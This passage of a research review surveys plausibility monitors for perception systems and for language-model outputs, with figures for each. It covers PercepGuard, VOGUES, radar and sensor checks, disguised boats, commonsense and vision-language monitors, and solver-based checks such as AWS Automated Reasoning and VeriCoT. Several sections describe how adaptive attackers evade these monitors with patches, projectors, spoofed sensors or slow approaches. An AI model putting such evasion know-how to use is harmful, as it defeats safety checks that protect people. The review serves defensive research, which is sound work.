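This method is better at choosing between headings than at raising an alarm. It rescales each feature's distances within every frame, so the best-fitting heading gets 0 and the worst gets 1. The totals therefore rank the 21 headings but do not show whether the best one fits well. If the network mistook reflections from a fence for a car, one heading would still rank first. Engert and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and they tested the method indoors with one car and a stationary radar.

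The check also uses the same radar data as the network, so only its physical rules are independent of the network. Radar waves that bounce off a wall can create reflections where there is no vehicle. These could cause a shared error, in which the network detects a vehicle that isn't there and the monitor accepts the detection because of the same reflections.

### Comparing an object's class with its motion

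An object's movement can also conflict with the class a detector assigns it. PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues introduced in *That Person Moves Like A Car* in 2023, checks for this conflict to defend against attacks that make a detector misclassify an object. For example, an attacker might mount a screen on the back of a car and display a pattern that makes the detector in the car behind report a person. That car might then brake hard on a motorway.

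For each object, PercepGuard takes the sequence of boxes from the car's tracking software. A neural network predicts the object's class from the boxes' position, height and width, without using the image inside them. In ordinary driving, cars tend to have wide boxes that stay near the centre of the picture, while pedestrians have tall, narrow boxes that drift towards the edge as the car passes them. If the network's prediction differs from the detector's class, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

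On real driving video without attacks, the false-alarm rate was 5%, which would make most alarms false if attacks are rare. The network needed about five frames for a reliable guess. Man and colleagues calculate that this takes 0.17 seconds with a camera that records 30 frames a second. But their test video had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. Five frames from a faster camera would show much less movement, and the guess might be less reliable.

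PercepGuard caught nearly all simulated attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. Against adaptive attackers, the detection rate fell as they could alter more of the image. The rate was 98.7% for the smallest patch, 85.7% for the largest, and 42% when the attacker could project a pattern over more than half of the image.

PercepGuard misses some of these attacks because the boxes show only movement relative to the camera. When one car follows another at the same speed, the car in front hardly moves in the picture. A pedestrian seen from a stopped car may hardly move either. The speed of the car carrying the camera distinguishes the two cases. If it is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and the object ahead stays at the same distance, a "person" there would have to be running at that speed.

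Man and colleagues therefore added the car's own speed, measured by its speed sensor, and its speed relative to the object, measured by lidar. They tested this version in a driving simulator against adaptive attackers who used the largest patch and controlled different sets of sensors.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
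| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.7% |

The rise from 85.7% to 99.4% may not be entirely due to the speed measurements, because the lower figure comes from real video and the higher one from simulation. The figures within the table are directly comparable, though, and they show that a check is more useful when its evidence comes from a source that neither the error nor the attacker can affect. The speed sensor made a large difference as long as its readings were not falsified. Lidar mattered less, since the monitor can already infer relative speed from how quickly a box grows or shrinks. An attacker who controls all three sensors can make the evidence agree with the false class.

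The researchers also tried real attacks with a screen and a projector, and PercepGuard caught 43 of 45. In both attacks it missed, the cars were moving at two miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

A detection's class and motion can also agree when the motion is false. Some attacks leave the class alone and shift the box, so that a car driving straight ahead appears to change lanes. That movement is normal for a car, so *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for the parts of each object, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels, and matches them to the boxes. A box with no matching parts suggests that an attacker has moved it. The monitor may also find parts that match no box, which suggests that the system has lost an object. A check on boxes alone can't reveal this.

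VOGUES caught 99.5% of digital attacks and about 94% of physical ones by attackers who did not know about it, with an overall false-alarm rate of 3.3%. Adaptive attacks that worked on digital images failed when the researchers tried them physically. VOGUES can't detect a realistic fake object, because a convincing picture of a person has a head and limbs too. It finds these parts with different software from the detector's, but relies on the same camera.

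Later work suggests that high detection rates may not last. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of drone trackers, reduced the detection rate of PercepGuard's camera-only version to an average of 2.8%.

A second sensor should make such attacks harder, since an attack that removes an object from the lidar data may achieve nothing if the camera still detects it. But researchers have rarely tested this. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, only 4 of 59 published attacks on object detection or positioning were evaluated on systems that combine sensors.

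### Disguised boats

A disguise can make a camera system misidentify a boat without any attack on its software. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied uncrewed boats that carry explosives and look like ordinary fishing or pleasure craft. A camera on shore estimates what kind of boat is approaching, and radar measures how it moves. The attacker controls the boat's appearance but, in this study, can't falsify the radar measurement. To pass the radar check, the boat has to move like the vessel it imitates.

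The simplest comparison is to check that both sensors report a boat, much as the assertion by Kang and colleagues compares camera and lidar detections. This would catch a boat that the camera misses, because the radar would still track it. Reifschneider, for example, found that printed patterns on the hull hid a boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts. But a disguised boat would pass this check, because both sensors report it.

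Reifschneider therefore tested two checks on movement, one on the boat's speed and one on its closing rate, which is how fast the distance between the boat and the protected site is shrinking. A boat that passes the site at 20 knots has a high speed but a low closing rate. Reifschneider used a week of recorded traffic off the US coast to set separate cutoffs for different kinds of boat, aiming to flag about 5% of harmless approaches. For pleasure craft, the cutoffs were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate.

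There are no public recordings of such attacks, so Reifschneider took recorded approaches by harmless boats and replaced the last part with a simulated run towards the site. For boats disguised as pleasure craft, the checks flagged these shares of direct runs that began within four nautical miles:

| Speed of the run | Speed check | Closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
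| 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| 30.3 knots | 96% | 99% |

A speed of 15 or 20 knots is normal for a pleasure boat, so the speed check detects little that is unusual. Pleasure boats much less often head straight for a protected site at that speed. The low figures in the table overstate what the checks achieved, because the harmless part of the recording triggered most of those alarms.

Using the camera to identify the kind of boat added only three to five percentage points to the share of runs flagged. With a single closing-rate cutoff for every kind of boat, the check still flagged 91% of the runs at 15 knots and 90% at 20 knots, so most of its success came from measuring movement towards the site. The two simple checks also did better on direct runs than several statistical models that used more features, the best of which caught about 80% at 15 and 20 knots.

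When Reifschneider used both checks together, they flagged 4.9% of all harmless approaches but 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. The rate for pleasure craft matters more because a pleasure boat is the most believable disguise for a fast attacker. False alarms were also more common among boats that came close to the site. The closing-rate check flagged 31% of the recorded harmless approaches on which the simulated attacks were based.

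An attacker who wants to avoid both alarms has to approach slowly. A boat that closes at less than 10.9 knots needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from six nautical miles away, compared with about 11 minutes for a direct run at 30 knots. The defenders can use the extra time to send a patrol boat or look more closely. Approaching at an angle lowers the closing rate, but a boat that goes faster to make up for the longer route triggers the speed check.

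The checks do not guarantee a useful warning. If a boat behaves plausibly for most of its approach and turns towards the site late, the alarm may come a minute or less before it arrives. A boat that stays below both cutoffs may never trigger an alarm.

The results also depend on simplifications that favour the monitor. Reifschneider used position reports from ships' transponders instead of radar tracks, which are noisier and sometimes break off. He also assumed that the system always matches the camera's detection to the right radar track. In a crowded harbour, the system could match them wrongly and compare one boat's appearance with another boat's movement.

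### Faulty and misaligned sensors

A second sensor is most useful if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a fault in shared software, both will do so about once in 200 cases, which is 50 times as often.

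Software that combines sensor data often assumes that the sensors fail independently, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but not a radar. It can be wrong when a software fault delays or freezes the data before the system combines them.

Calibration faults are harder to notice because each sensor still seems to work normally. To combine measurements, the system needs to know exactly where each sensor is and which way it points. If a knock turns a camera by two degrees, an object 50 metres away appears about 1.75 metres to the side of its true position, or half the width of a lane. The camera's pictures stay sharp and its detections stay steady, so only a comparison with something outside the camera, such as a map or another sensor, reveals the fault.

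Geissler and colleagues tested whether their checks could find such faults on a simulated motorway with 12 radars. For each sensor, the monitor counts misses, which are objects it should have detected because other sensors did. The monitor then compares average misses over five-second intervals with those from a period without faults.

When the researchers turned one radar by a few degrees, the vehicles it reported appeared to drive off the road, and the estimated probability that they existed fell. The radar also began to miss vehicles that a neighbouring radar detected. In a second simulation, the researchers placed two lidars at a city junction and blocked part of one lidar's view, as a splash of mud would. The blocked lidar's misses increased, which identified it as the faulty one.

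Misses can also point to the wrong sensor. In another test, the researchers made one radar accept signals that were too weak, so it reported vehicles that did not exist. The neighbouring radars could not detect these vehicles, so the monitor recorded misses for those healthy radars. A person who knows this pattern can trace it to the radar between them, but a system that switched off the sensors with the most misses would keep the faulty one. Geissler and colleagues also assumed that only one sensor is faulty at a time. If mud blocked the same part of both lidars' views, neither would record a miss there.

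*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that when two sensors disagree, the system could predict the current scene from earlier ones and the car's own movement, then compare the prediction with each sensor's data. If the camera differs sharply from the prediction and the radar does not, the camera is probably at fault. But like a steadiness check, this method can mistake a sudden event for an error, and if only the camera detected the event, the system could wrongly trust the radar.

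The autonomous racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares each measurement with a predicted value and switches to a degraded mode if the difference is too large. It makes an emergency stop if satellite positioning and lidar both show critical differences at the same time. Requiring both reduces the risk that a single faulty sensor will stop the car at high speed, although a critical difference in one other sensor is enough to stop it.

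### Unusual objects

A monitor can flag some real objects as implausible. Xie and colleagues rebuilt VOGUES for a drone that follows a person. During normal tracking, the monitor raised an alarm 3.7% of the time. When the person used an ordinary umbrella, this rose to 66.3%, although the drone's tracker mostly kept working. An umbrella hides much of the body from above, so the monitor probably failed to detect the body parts it checks for.

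Geissler and colleagues' rule against small, fast objects has a similar weakness. Many motorcycles are only slightly longer than 2 metres. If a car hides part of a motorcycle travelling at motorway speed, the motorcycle's visible length can fall below the limit, and the monitor will flag the detection as implausible. Geissler and colleagues acknowledge that partly hidden objects can trigger the rule, but they expect the effect to be brief.

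Normal patterns also vary from place to place. Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard on American driving video, in which pedestrians appear more often on the right because cars drive on that side. They advise against using the same network in Britain without further training.

Given such cases, a monitor should not delete an object just because its class or motion looks wrong. Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the software that plans the car's route, rather than tell it to ignore the object. If the detector calls the car ahead a person, the class is wrong, but something is still in the road.

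## Checking a described scene against commonsense knowledge

Physics can show that a pedestrian five metres tall is implausible, but much of what people know about a street isn't about size or speed. They know that mailboxes stay where they are, that stop signs are red and that people have heads. To apply such knowledge, a program needs a description of the scene in words or categories, not just raw pixels.

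### From a sentence to a verdict

The reasonableness monitors mentioned in the first section start from a sentence, of the kind that image-captioning software produces. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, gives a detailed account of how they work. For the sentence "a mailbox crosses the street", the steps are:

1. A parser labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and picks out the actor (the mailbox), the action (crossing) and the object (the street).
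2. The monitor looks these words up in ConceptNet, a public database that stores everyday facts as links between words, such as "a mailbox is an object".
3. It reduces the verb to a primitive, one of a few basic physical actions from a theory of language that Roger Schank published in 1972. The primitives include moving, pushing, grasping and eating. The monitor chooses the one that the fewest "is a" links separate from the verb, which for "cross" is "move".
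4. It uses the same links to sort the actor and object into broad categories, such as person, animal, plant, vehicle, object or weather.
5. It compares these categories with the rules for the primitive. Only people, animals and vehicles can move on their own, and a mailbox is an object, so the verdict is "unreasonable".

The monitor then prints its reason, which is that a mailbox is an object that cannot move on its own.

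If the sentence adds "in a hurricane", the verdict changes because the action becomes pushing, which weather can do to an object. Gilpin wrote such exceptions by hand for hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods. In the 2018 talk *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, Gilpin suggested using a weather sensor, instead of the caption, to detect the hurricane. This would be safer, because a caption that wrongly mentioned both a moving mailbox and a hurricane would otherwise pass.

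### Tests on 100 sentences

Gilpin wrote 100 sentences to test the monitor, half of them reasonable and half not. It judged 82 correctly.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable sentence | 42 | 8 |
| Reasonable sentence | 10 | 40 |

Recall was therefore 84%, precision 81% and the false-alarm rate 20%. Precision was this high because half of the sentences were unreasonable. If only 50 in 1,000 were, the same monitor would raise 42 correct alarms and 190 false ones, and its precision would be 18%.

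ConceptNet caused 14 of the 18 errors, and the parser caused the other four. For example, the monitor accepted "a hamburger crossing the street" because ConceptNet links hamburgers to food and food to animals, and animals can move. An earlier version also listed the false fact that food is an animal among its reasons for rejecting "a penguin eats food". It concluded that a penguin, which lives in Antarctica, could not be in the same place as food, which lives in a refrigerator.

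Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, also applied the method to driving decisions. The monitor correctly judged all 24 combinations of four traffic light states, three actions, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. This is a modest result, since rules for so few cases are easy to write. They also asked 100 people to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations, and the average was 3.94 out of 5. These ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, not whether they are right.

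Gilpin did not test the monitor on machine-generated captions, and acknowledges that these would be harder. Captioning software mostly produces reasonable sentences that may not match the picture. The caption "a dog crosses the street" breaks no rule about dogs or streets, even if the picture shows a child.

### Checking a sign's colour and shape

A monitor can avoid this dependence on captions by extracting several facts from the image itself and checking that they fit together. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, did this for German traffic signs. One neural network names the sign, a second its colour and a third its shape. The law fixes the colour and shape of every sign, so the researchers could write rules such as:

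stop sign ⇒ red and octagonal

There are 43 kinds of sign and 1,720 possible combinations of name, colour and shape. The rules allow 43 of these combinations, one for each kind of sign. If the networks output any other combination, the monitor rejects the image. If the combination is allowed, the monitor then checks the networks' confidence scores and rejects the image if they are too low.

The aim was to reject pictures unrelated to the task, such as textures and household scenes. Kirchheim and colleagues measured how many normal images a method wrongly rejects when it is strict enough to catch 95% of the unrelated ones. They repeated the test with photographs of primates and fruit.

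| Normal images | Confidence of one network | Several networks, no rules | Several networks with rules | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Primates | 22.1% | 14.1% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Fruit | 18.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% | 0.1% |

The rules helped with traffic signs, but most of the improvement came from using three networks instead of one. Adding a fourth network, trained on example outliers to recognise whether an image shows a sign at all, reduced the figure to 0.13%. For primates, the rules mostly restate a family tree (a gibbon is an ape, and an ape is not a monkey), and they made the result slightly worse.

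Without the confidence scores, the rules caught about 72% of the outliers (images that were not traffic signs). This figure follows from the rules' reported score of 86%. For a yes-or-no check, that score is the average of the share of outliers caught and the share of normal images passed, and the rules passed almost all real signs. If the networks had output names, colours and shapes at random, only one outlier in 40 would have passed, but more than one in four did. The networks process the same picture, and a round blue object resembles a round blue sign. In one example, the classifier labelled such an object "keep left" with 96% confidence, and the colour and shape matched that sign.

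The rules also caught errors they were not designed for. One network classified a partly covered sign as "keep right", which should be a blue circle, but the other networks correctly identified a yellow square. Kirchheim and colleagues' measure counts rejecting this image as a false alarm because it does show a traffic sign. For a plausibility monitor, the rejection is a success because the model's answer was wrong. In the primate test, the model had misclassified 47% of the normal images that the rules rejected, compared with 19% of all normal images.

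Each extra attribute adds another network that can make mistakes. If eight networks were each right 98% of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would be right for only 85% of images. Kirchheim and colleagues argue that adding attributes and rules may make such a system unusable but not unsafe, because it will reject more images and never accept one that it rejected before. That holds if the system does something safe when it rejects an image, but a car that ignored every rejected stop sign would be more dangerous with more rules.

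### Looking for the parts of a person

People and cars don't have legally fixed attributes as traffic signs do, but they do have typical parts. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) looks for these parts to check whether a box contains the right kind of object. VOGUES, described in the previous section, also looks for body parts, but to find out whether an attacker has moved a box.

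Their monitor crops the image to the box and converts it to an outline that depends little on colour and lighting. A small network then estimates whether each of ten parts is present. Five belong to people (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five to cars (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate). A second network uses these ten estimates to predict the class. The monitor raises an alarm if the detector reported a person but the second network predicts something else.

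The conversion to outlines helps the monitor in bad weather. In simulated fog, the monitor classified 85% of people correctly, compared with 35% for a version without the conversion.

Keser and colleagues first applied the monitor, without adapting it, to a detector's output on everyday photographs. They looked for hallucinated objects, meaning boxes that overlap no labelled object of the same class. The monitor caught only 4% of about 3,000 hallucinated people and 12% of hallucinated cars. But the researchers examined more than 50 of the misses and found that most were due to missing or inaccurate labels. In those cases, raising no alarm may have been correct, so the monitor's true recall is unknown and probably higher.

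They then tested it on driving images with a different detector and counted badly placed boxes as errors too. This time they also tried training the monitor on examples of the detector's mistakes.

| Boxes checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, before extra training | 1% | 83% |
| Pedestrians, after extra training | 95% | 72% |
| Cars, before extra training | 7% | 96% |
| Cars, after extra training | 56% | 81% |

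The improvement is large, but it is weak evidence that knowing the parts of a person is enough to catch errors, because the monitor also learned from the extra training what this particular detector's mistakes look like. It may need retraining if the detector changes.

Partly hidden objects are also hard to check. A box around half a person may be in the wrong place, or it may be correct because a tree covers the other half, and the monitor can't tell which from the inside of the box. Keser (2023) acknowledges in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* that the monitor, like the steadiness checks, also has nothing to examine when the detector misses someone completely.

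### Traffic lights on a truck

Real traffic produces exceptions like the mailbox on the back of a lorry. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a Tesla that drove behind a truck carrying traffic lights. The car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car, and its autopilot disengaged. Other cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards.

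A rule that traffic lights do not move would raise an alarm behind the truck, but for the wrong reason. The detector correctly identified the objects as traffic lights, but the car mistakenly treated them as signals it had to obey. To prevent such mistakes with written rules, someone would have to anticipate lights on trucks, signs on billboards, signs on clothing and many other cases.

Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model to check whether anything in a driving scene could make the car behave wrongly. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects with short phrases about their surroundings, such as "near the road". The model was then prompted to reason step by step about the scene. They built 69 test cases in a driving simulator: 20 ordinary encounters with signs and traffic lights, 34 with signs on billboards or traffic lights on trucks, and 15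 with something strange in the next lane, such as an elephant.

They concluded that the model could recognise these problems and that its reasons generally agreed with human judgement. It was less useful for a robot that used a neural network to handle objects, because the robot often failed in erratic ways that one could not predict from a sensible reading of the scene.

The language model in this design receives only text, so it cannot find the problem if the list contains a truck and a traffic light but does not mention that the light is on the truck. The pipeline in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore also describes the character of the whole scene. Vision-language models take images as well as text, which removes the need for a description.

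But an attacker could mislead a model that takes images as input by showing the camera a picture designed to do so. For this reason, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, gave their language model only text. The model checked a history of the car's detections for inconsistencies, such as a stop sign that turned into a speed-limit sign. It detected most of the simulated attacks, and a large model did better than two small ones.

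### Catch rates, false alarms and delay

A language model takes longer to process a scene than a camera takes to capture it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) therefore splits monitoring into two stages. The first is a fast check that detects unfamiliar inputs by comparing a numerical summary of the current scene with summaries stored from normal operation. This check doesn't determine whether an unusual scene is a problem. A language model does that in the slower second stage, and the software that plans the robot's movements allows for the delay.

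*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested a similar fast check for uncrewed vessels, using a small set of images to which the researchers had added hazards. When the check raises an alarm, the vessel carries out a fallback manoeuvre until a human takes over.

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) asked a vision-language model for a single word, "normal" or "anomaly". *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate method on 235 short videos made with a video generator.

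| Monitor | What it had to find | Caught | False alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundation models on the bridge* | Hazards edited into images of the sea | All | About 4% of normal images | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Runwal and colleagues | Damaged roads | 47% | 17% of alarms | About 0.5 seconds |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Wrong reactions by a car | 77% (85 of 110) | 12% of normal clips (15 of 125) | 47 seconds |

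The perfect catch rate for vessels comes from a small test with artificial hazards. Even the low false-alarm rate of 4% could be a burden in practice, because with a check every two seconds it would mean 72 false alarms an hour.

Runwal and colleagues reduced the time per check from 25 seconds to half a second, partly by compressing the model (storing its numbers less precisely). Compression can make the model much worse at detecting problems. With one method, it caught 47% of damaged roads in still images but only 10.6% of anomalies in video. The 47% also doesn't directly measure common sense, because a pothole is a hazard wherever it appears, unlike a traffic light, which is a problem only in the wrong place.

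Adejumo and colleagues tested common sense more directly. Their monitor judges the car's reaction, since an unusual scene is not itself an error. It shows a vision-language model the part of the video before the car reacts and asks whether a good driver would continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then compares the answer with the car's movement. If a stop sign is only a picture on a billboard, the expected action is to continue, so a car that stops triggers an alarm. When the same model judged whole videos in one step, it caught only 59 of the 110 wrong reactions, but it raised nine false alarms, compared with 15 for the two-step monitor.

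The monitor was much better at detecting unnecessary reactions than missing ones. In a variant of the test, it flagged 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose lying across the road. Ignoring a hazard is usually the more dangerous mistake. The monitor also treats slowing down as equivalent to continuing, so it raises no alarm if the car should have slowed down and did not.

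The 47-second delay is the median for the same variant, running on a powerful data-centre processor. At 72 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 900 metres in that time. The method could help engineers review recorded drives, but it is far too slow to stop a car from driving over the hose.

### Written rules and language models compared

The main advantage of written rules is that people can inspect them. When Gilpin's monitor accepts a moving hamburger, someone can use its printed reasons to trace the error to a false fact and delete that fact. A safety inspector can go through Kirchheim and colleagues' 43 permitted combinations one by one and check whether any is missing.

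Inspection can also reveal mistakes in the rules. In *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019), a car does not comply with the safe-driving policy if a pedestrian is in its path. The version of the rule printed in the 2020 thesis reverses the outcomes, so the car complies only if a pedestrian is in its path. The mistake may be only in the printed version, since the monitor passed all 24 driving tests. A reader can find such a mistake in a few lines of code, but not by reading the billions of numbers in a language model.

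The main weakness of written rules is that covering enough cases takes a lot of labour. Gilpin used "eat" and "drink" to stand for the primitive "ingest" because ConceptNet had very few links for "ingest". A script extracted 221 candidate rules from the Massachusetts driving manual, which Gilpin then cut to 90.

Exceptions are harder still, because each one can let errors through. Suppose a monitor makes an exception for the mailbox on the lorry, with a rule that an object may move if the sentence also mentions a vehicle. The monitor would then accept "a mailbox crosses the street in front of a lorry". A better rule would require the vehicle to be carrying the mailbox, but the caption may not include that detail. Even simple facts have exceptions. A rule that bananas are yellow, similar to the rules in the fruit test, rejects a green one.

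A language model needs no separate rule for lorries, billboards or hurricanes. Adejumo and colleagues used one model, without further training, on 15 families of scenes. But it can be wrong about a whole family. Half of the 42 errors in the variant test came from scenes with a mural, where the simpler one-step method did better.

It is also harder to know why a language model reached its verdict. Gilpin's monitor derives its explanation from the facts and rules that produced the verdict, whereas a language model generates its explanation as text, which may leave out what influenced the answer. Adejumo and colleagues compared eight models, and one result hints at this problem. InternVL3.5 named the right action for 22 of 72 videos when it was given only the beginning, and for 39 when it was given the whole video. For the other models compared in this way, the number changed by four or less.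 InternVL3.5 may have inferred what the car should do partly from what the car did, and an explanation that mentioned only the scene would have left this out.

Concealing the outcome prevents that mistake. Adejumo and colleagues also fixed in advance which movements are compatible with each expected action, and the model applied this rule correctly in 180 of 181 cases. An engineer can therefore trace an alarm back to the action the model expected. It is still uncertain why the model expected that action, and its expectations were often inexact. The model they chose named exactly the right action in only 31 of the 72 videos when it saw the beginning. A verdict can be correct even if the expectation is wrong, for example when the model expects the car to slow down, the right action is to continue, and the car stops.

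## Translating a language model's answer into logic and testing it against rules

When a company already has written rules, such as a refund policy, a monitor can combine them with a language model. The language model translates each answer into logical formulas, and a solver, an ordinary program that applies logic exactly, tests them against the rules. Simpler checks can catch many errors without any translation, so it makes sense to start with those.

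### Format, range, unit, date and arithmetic checks

Suppose a shop's chatbot writes: "Order 4471: three shirts at £20 each, total £70, weight 600 ml, delivery in −2 days, returns until 31 June." Five short checks each find an error.

| Check | Constraint | Error found |
|---|---|---|
| Format | An order number has eight digits | 4471 has four |
| Range | A delivery time is not negative | −2 days |
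| Unit | Weight is in grams or kilograms | 600 ml |
| Date | The date exists in the calendar | June has 30 days |
| Arithmetic | The total equals price times quantity | 3 × £20 is £60 |

Such checks take a few lines of code and rarely raise false alarms, but they pass any wrong value that has the right form. If the shirts really cost £25 each, a total of £60 passes the arithmetic check because it matches the wrong price. If the chatbot tells a customer that an unused item can be returned after 45 days, the answer passes all five checks, and finding out whether it is wrong requires the shop's own rule.

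### From a rule to a verdict

The shop accepts unused goods within 30 days and refuses all others. As a formula, the rule is:

returnable ⇔ (unused and days ≤ 30)

The double arrow means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is. The language model translates the chatbot's answer into the same symbols, separating the facts from the claim:

facts: unused and days = 45

claim: returnable

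The solver looks for values that make all the formulas in a set true at once. The monitor runs it twice, once with the claim and once with its negation.

| Rule, facts and claim | Rule, facts and opposite of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Possible | The answer contradicts the rules |
| Possible | Impossible | The answer follows from the rules |
| Possible | Possible | The answer is compatible with the rules but not implied |

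If both combinations are impossible, the facts themselves conflict with the rules.

Because 45 is more than 30, the rule makes "returnable" false, so the answer contradicts the rule. If the chatbot had said 20 days, the answer would follow from the rule. If it had said 20 days without mentioning that the item was unused, the answer would be compatible with the rule but not implied by it, because the rule only allows unused items to be returned.

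One mistranslated condition can reverse the verdict. If a rule allows returns within 30 days but its formula contains "days ≥ 30" instead of "days ≤ 30", the claim that an item can be returned after 45 days follows from the formula. The monitor then approves a wrong answer, even though the solver has made no mistake.

Smaller translation errors weaken the verdict. If the translation of the answer leaves out "days = 45", the verdict changes from a contradiction to "compatible but not implied". The same happens if the formula for the rule is a one-way implication, (unused and days ≤ 30) ⇒ returnable. It requires the shop to accept unused goods within 30 days but doesn't forbid it from accepting other returns.

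### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a monitor of this kind. AWS announced the preview in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promising "verifiable proof" that a language model's response is accurate. The service became generally available in August 2025.

An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first turn a company's policy document into variables and rules, which staff can review in structured English and test on examples. When a chatbot then answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into facts and claims. The solver compares the translations, and by default the system gives a verdict only if all three agree. Otherwise it reports that the translation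 is ambiguous. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns its findings but does not block anything, leaving the customer's software to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

An and colleagues use a park's admission policy to show the value of a solver. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot wrongly says no. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit normally costs $35.75. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits cuts the discount to 25%, yet a visitor who buys 15 of them pays only $35.34 in total. The solver found this case and returned "compatible but not implied". When asked to judge the chatbot's answer, the language models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved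 it.

### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of more than 99%, by which they mean that wrong approvals made up less than 1% of all decisions. They tested each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times. They made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a necessary condition.

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
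|---|---|---|---|
| Answer wrong | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Answer right | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, which gives a soundness of 99.4%, but a monitor that approved nothing would score 100%. Someone who receives an approved answer needs to know what share of approvals were wrong. That share was 10 of 179, or about one in 18.

If every unapproved answer counts as an alarm, the monitor's recall is 98%, its false-alarm rate 85% and its precision 36%. An and colleagues use "recall" differently, for the share of right answers that the system approved, which was 14.9%. They consider this trade-off appropriate for regulated industries, where a wrong approval can do more harm than a delay. A company can send unapproved answers to its staff or have a language model revise them using the solver's feedback.

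On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The checker itself approved the revised answers, so this doesn't show how many were right. In a separate test, it approved 23.6% of answers after up to ten revisions. A panel of language-model judges rejected about four in ten of those approved answers, or 10.1% of all answers. The judges make mistakes too, but they disagreed with the checker often enough that answers approved after repeated revision need an independent check.

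### Checking each step of an argument

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks each step a language model writes on the way to its answer. In one example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

The first step restates these facts, which VeriCoT finds in the question. The second step is that Charlie is at most 18. This does not follow from the facts alone, so a language model proposes the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The solver confirms that the step now follows. The third step is that children aged 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify, and this follows from a rule in the source document that covers everyone under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows.

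VeriCoT flags a step if it contradicts what came before, if no suitable premise supports it, or if the language model can't translate it into logic. Feng and colleagues write that a claim that Charlie is at most 15 would contradict the premise that Charlie is at most 18. The correct verdict is that the claim is compatible with the premise but not implied by it, since a person who is at most 18 may or may not be at most 15.

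The researchers tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Right answers when it passed | Right answers when it did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 79% |

The last column follows from the paper's other figures. Passing the check was informative for the puzzles but made little difference for the biomedical questions.

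The proposed premises are a likely weak point, because a wrong step can follow logically from a false premise. VeriCoT can use a language model to judge whether its premises are acceptable, and this model accepted between 84% and 93% of the commonsense premises. According to the *VeriCoT* paper, the method cannot guarantee that the premises or the original reasoning are correct.

A more recent system, *Prove What You Can* (2026), checks the parts of a proof separately, so one step that can't be translated into logic doesn't prevent the others from being checked. The share of the proof that passes indicates how far to trust the answer.

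### An independent test on contracts

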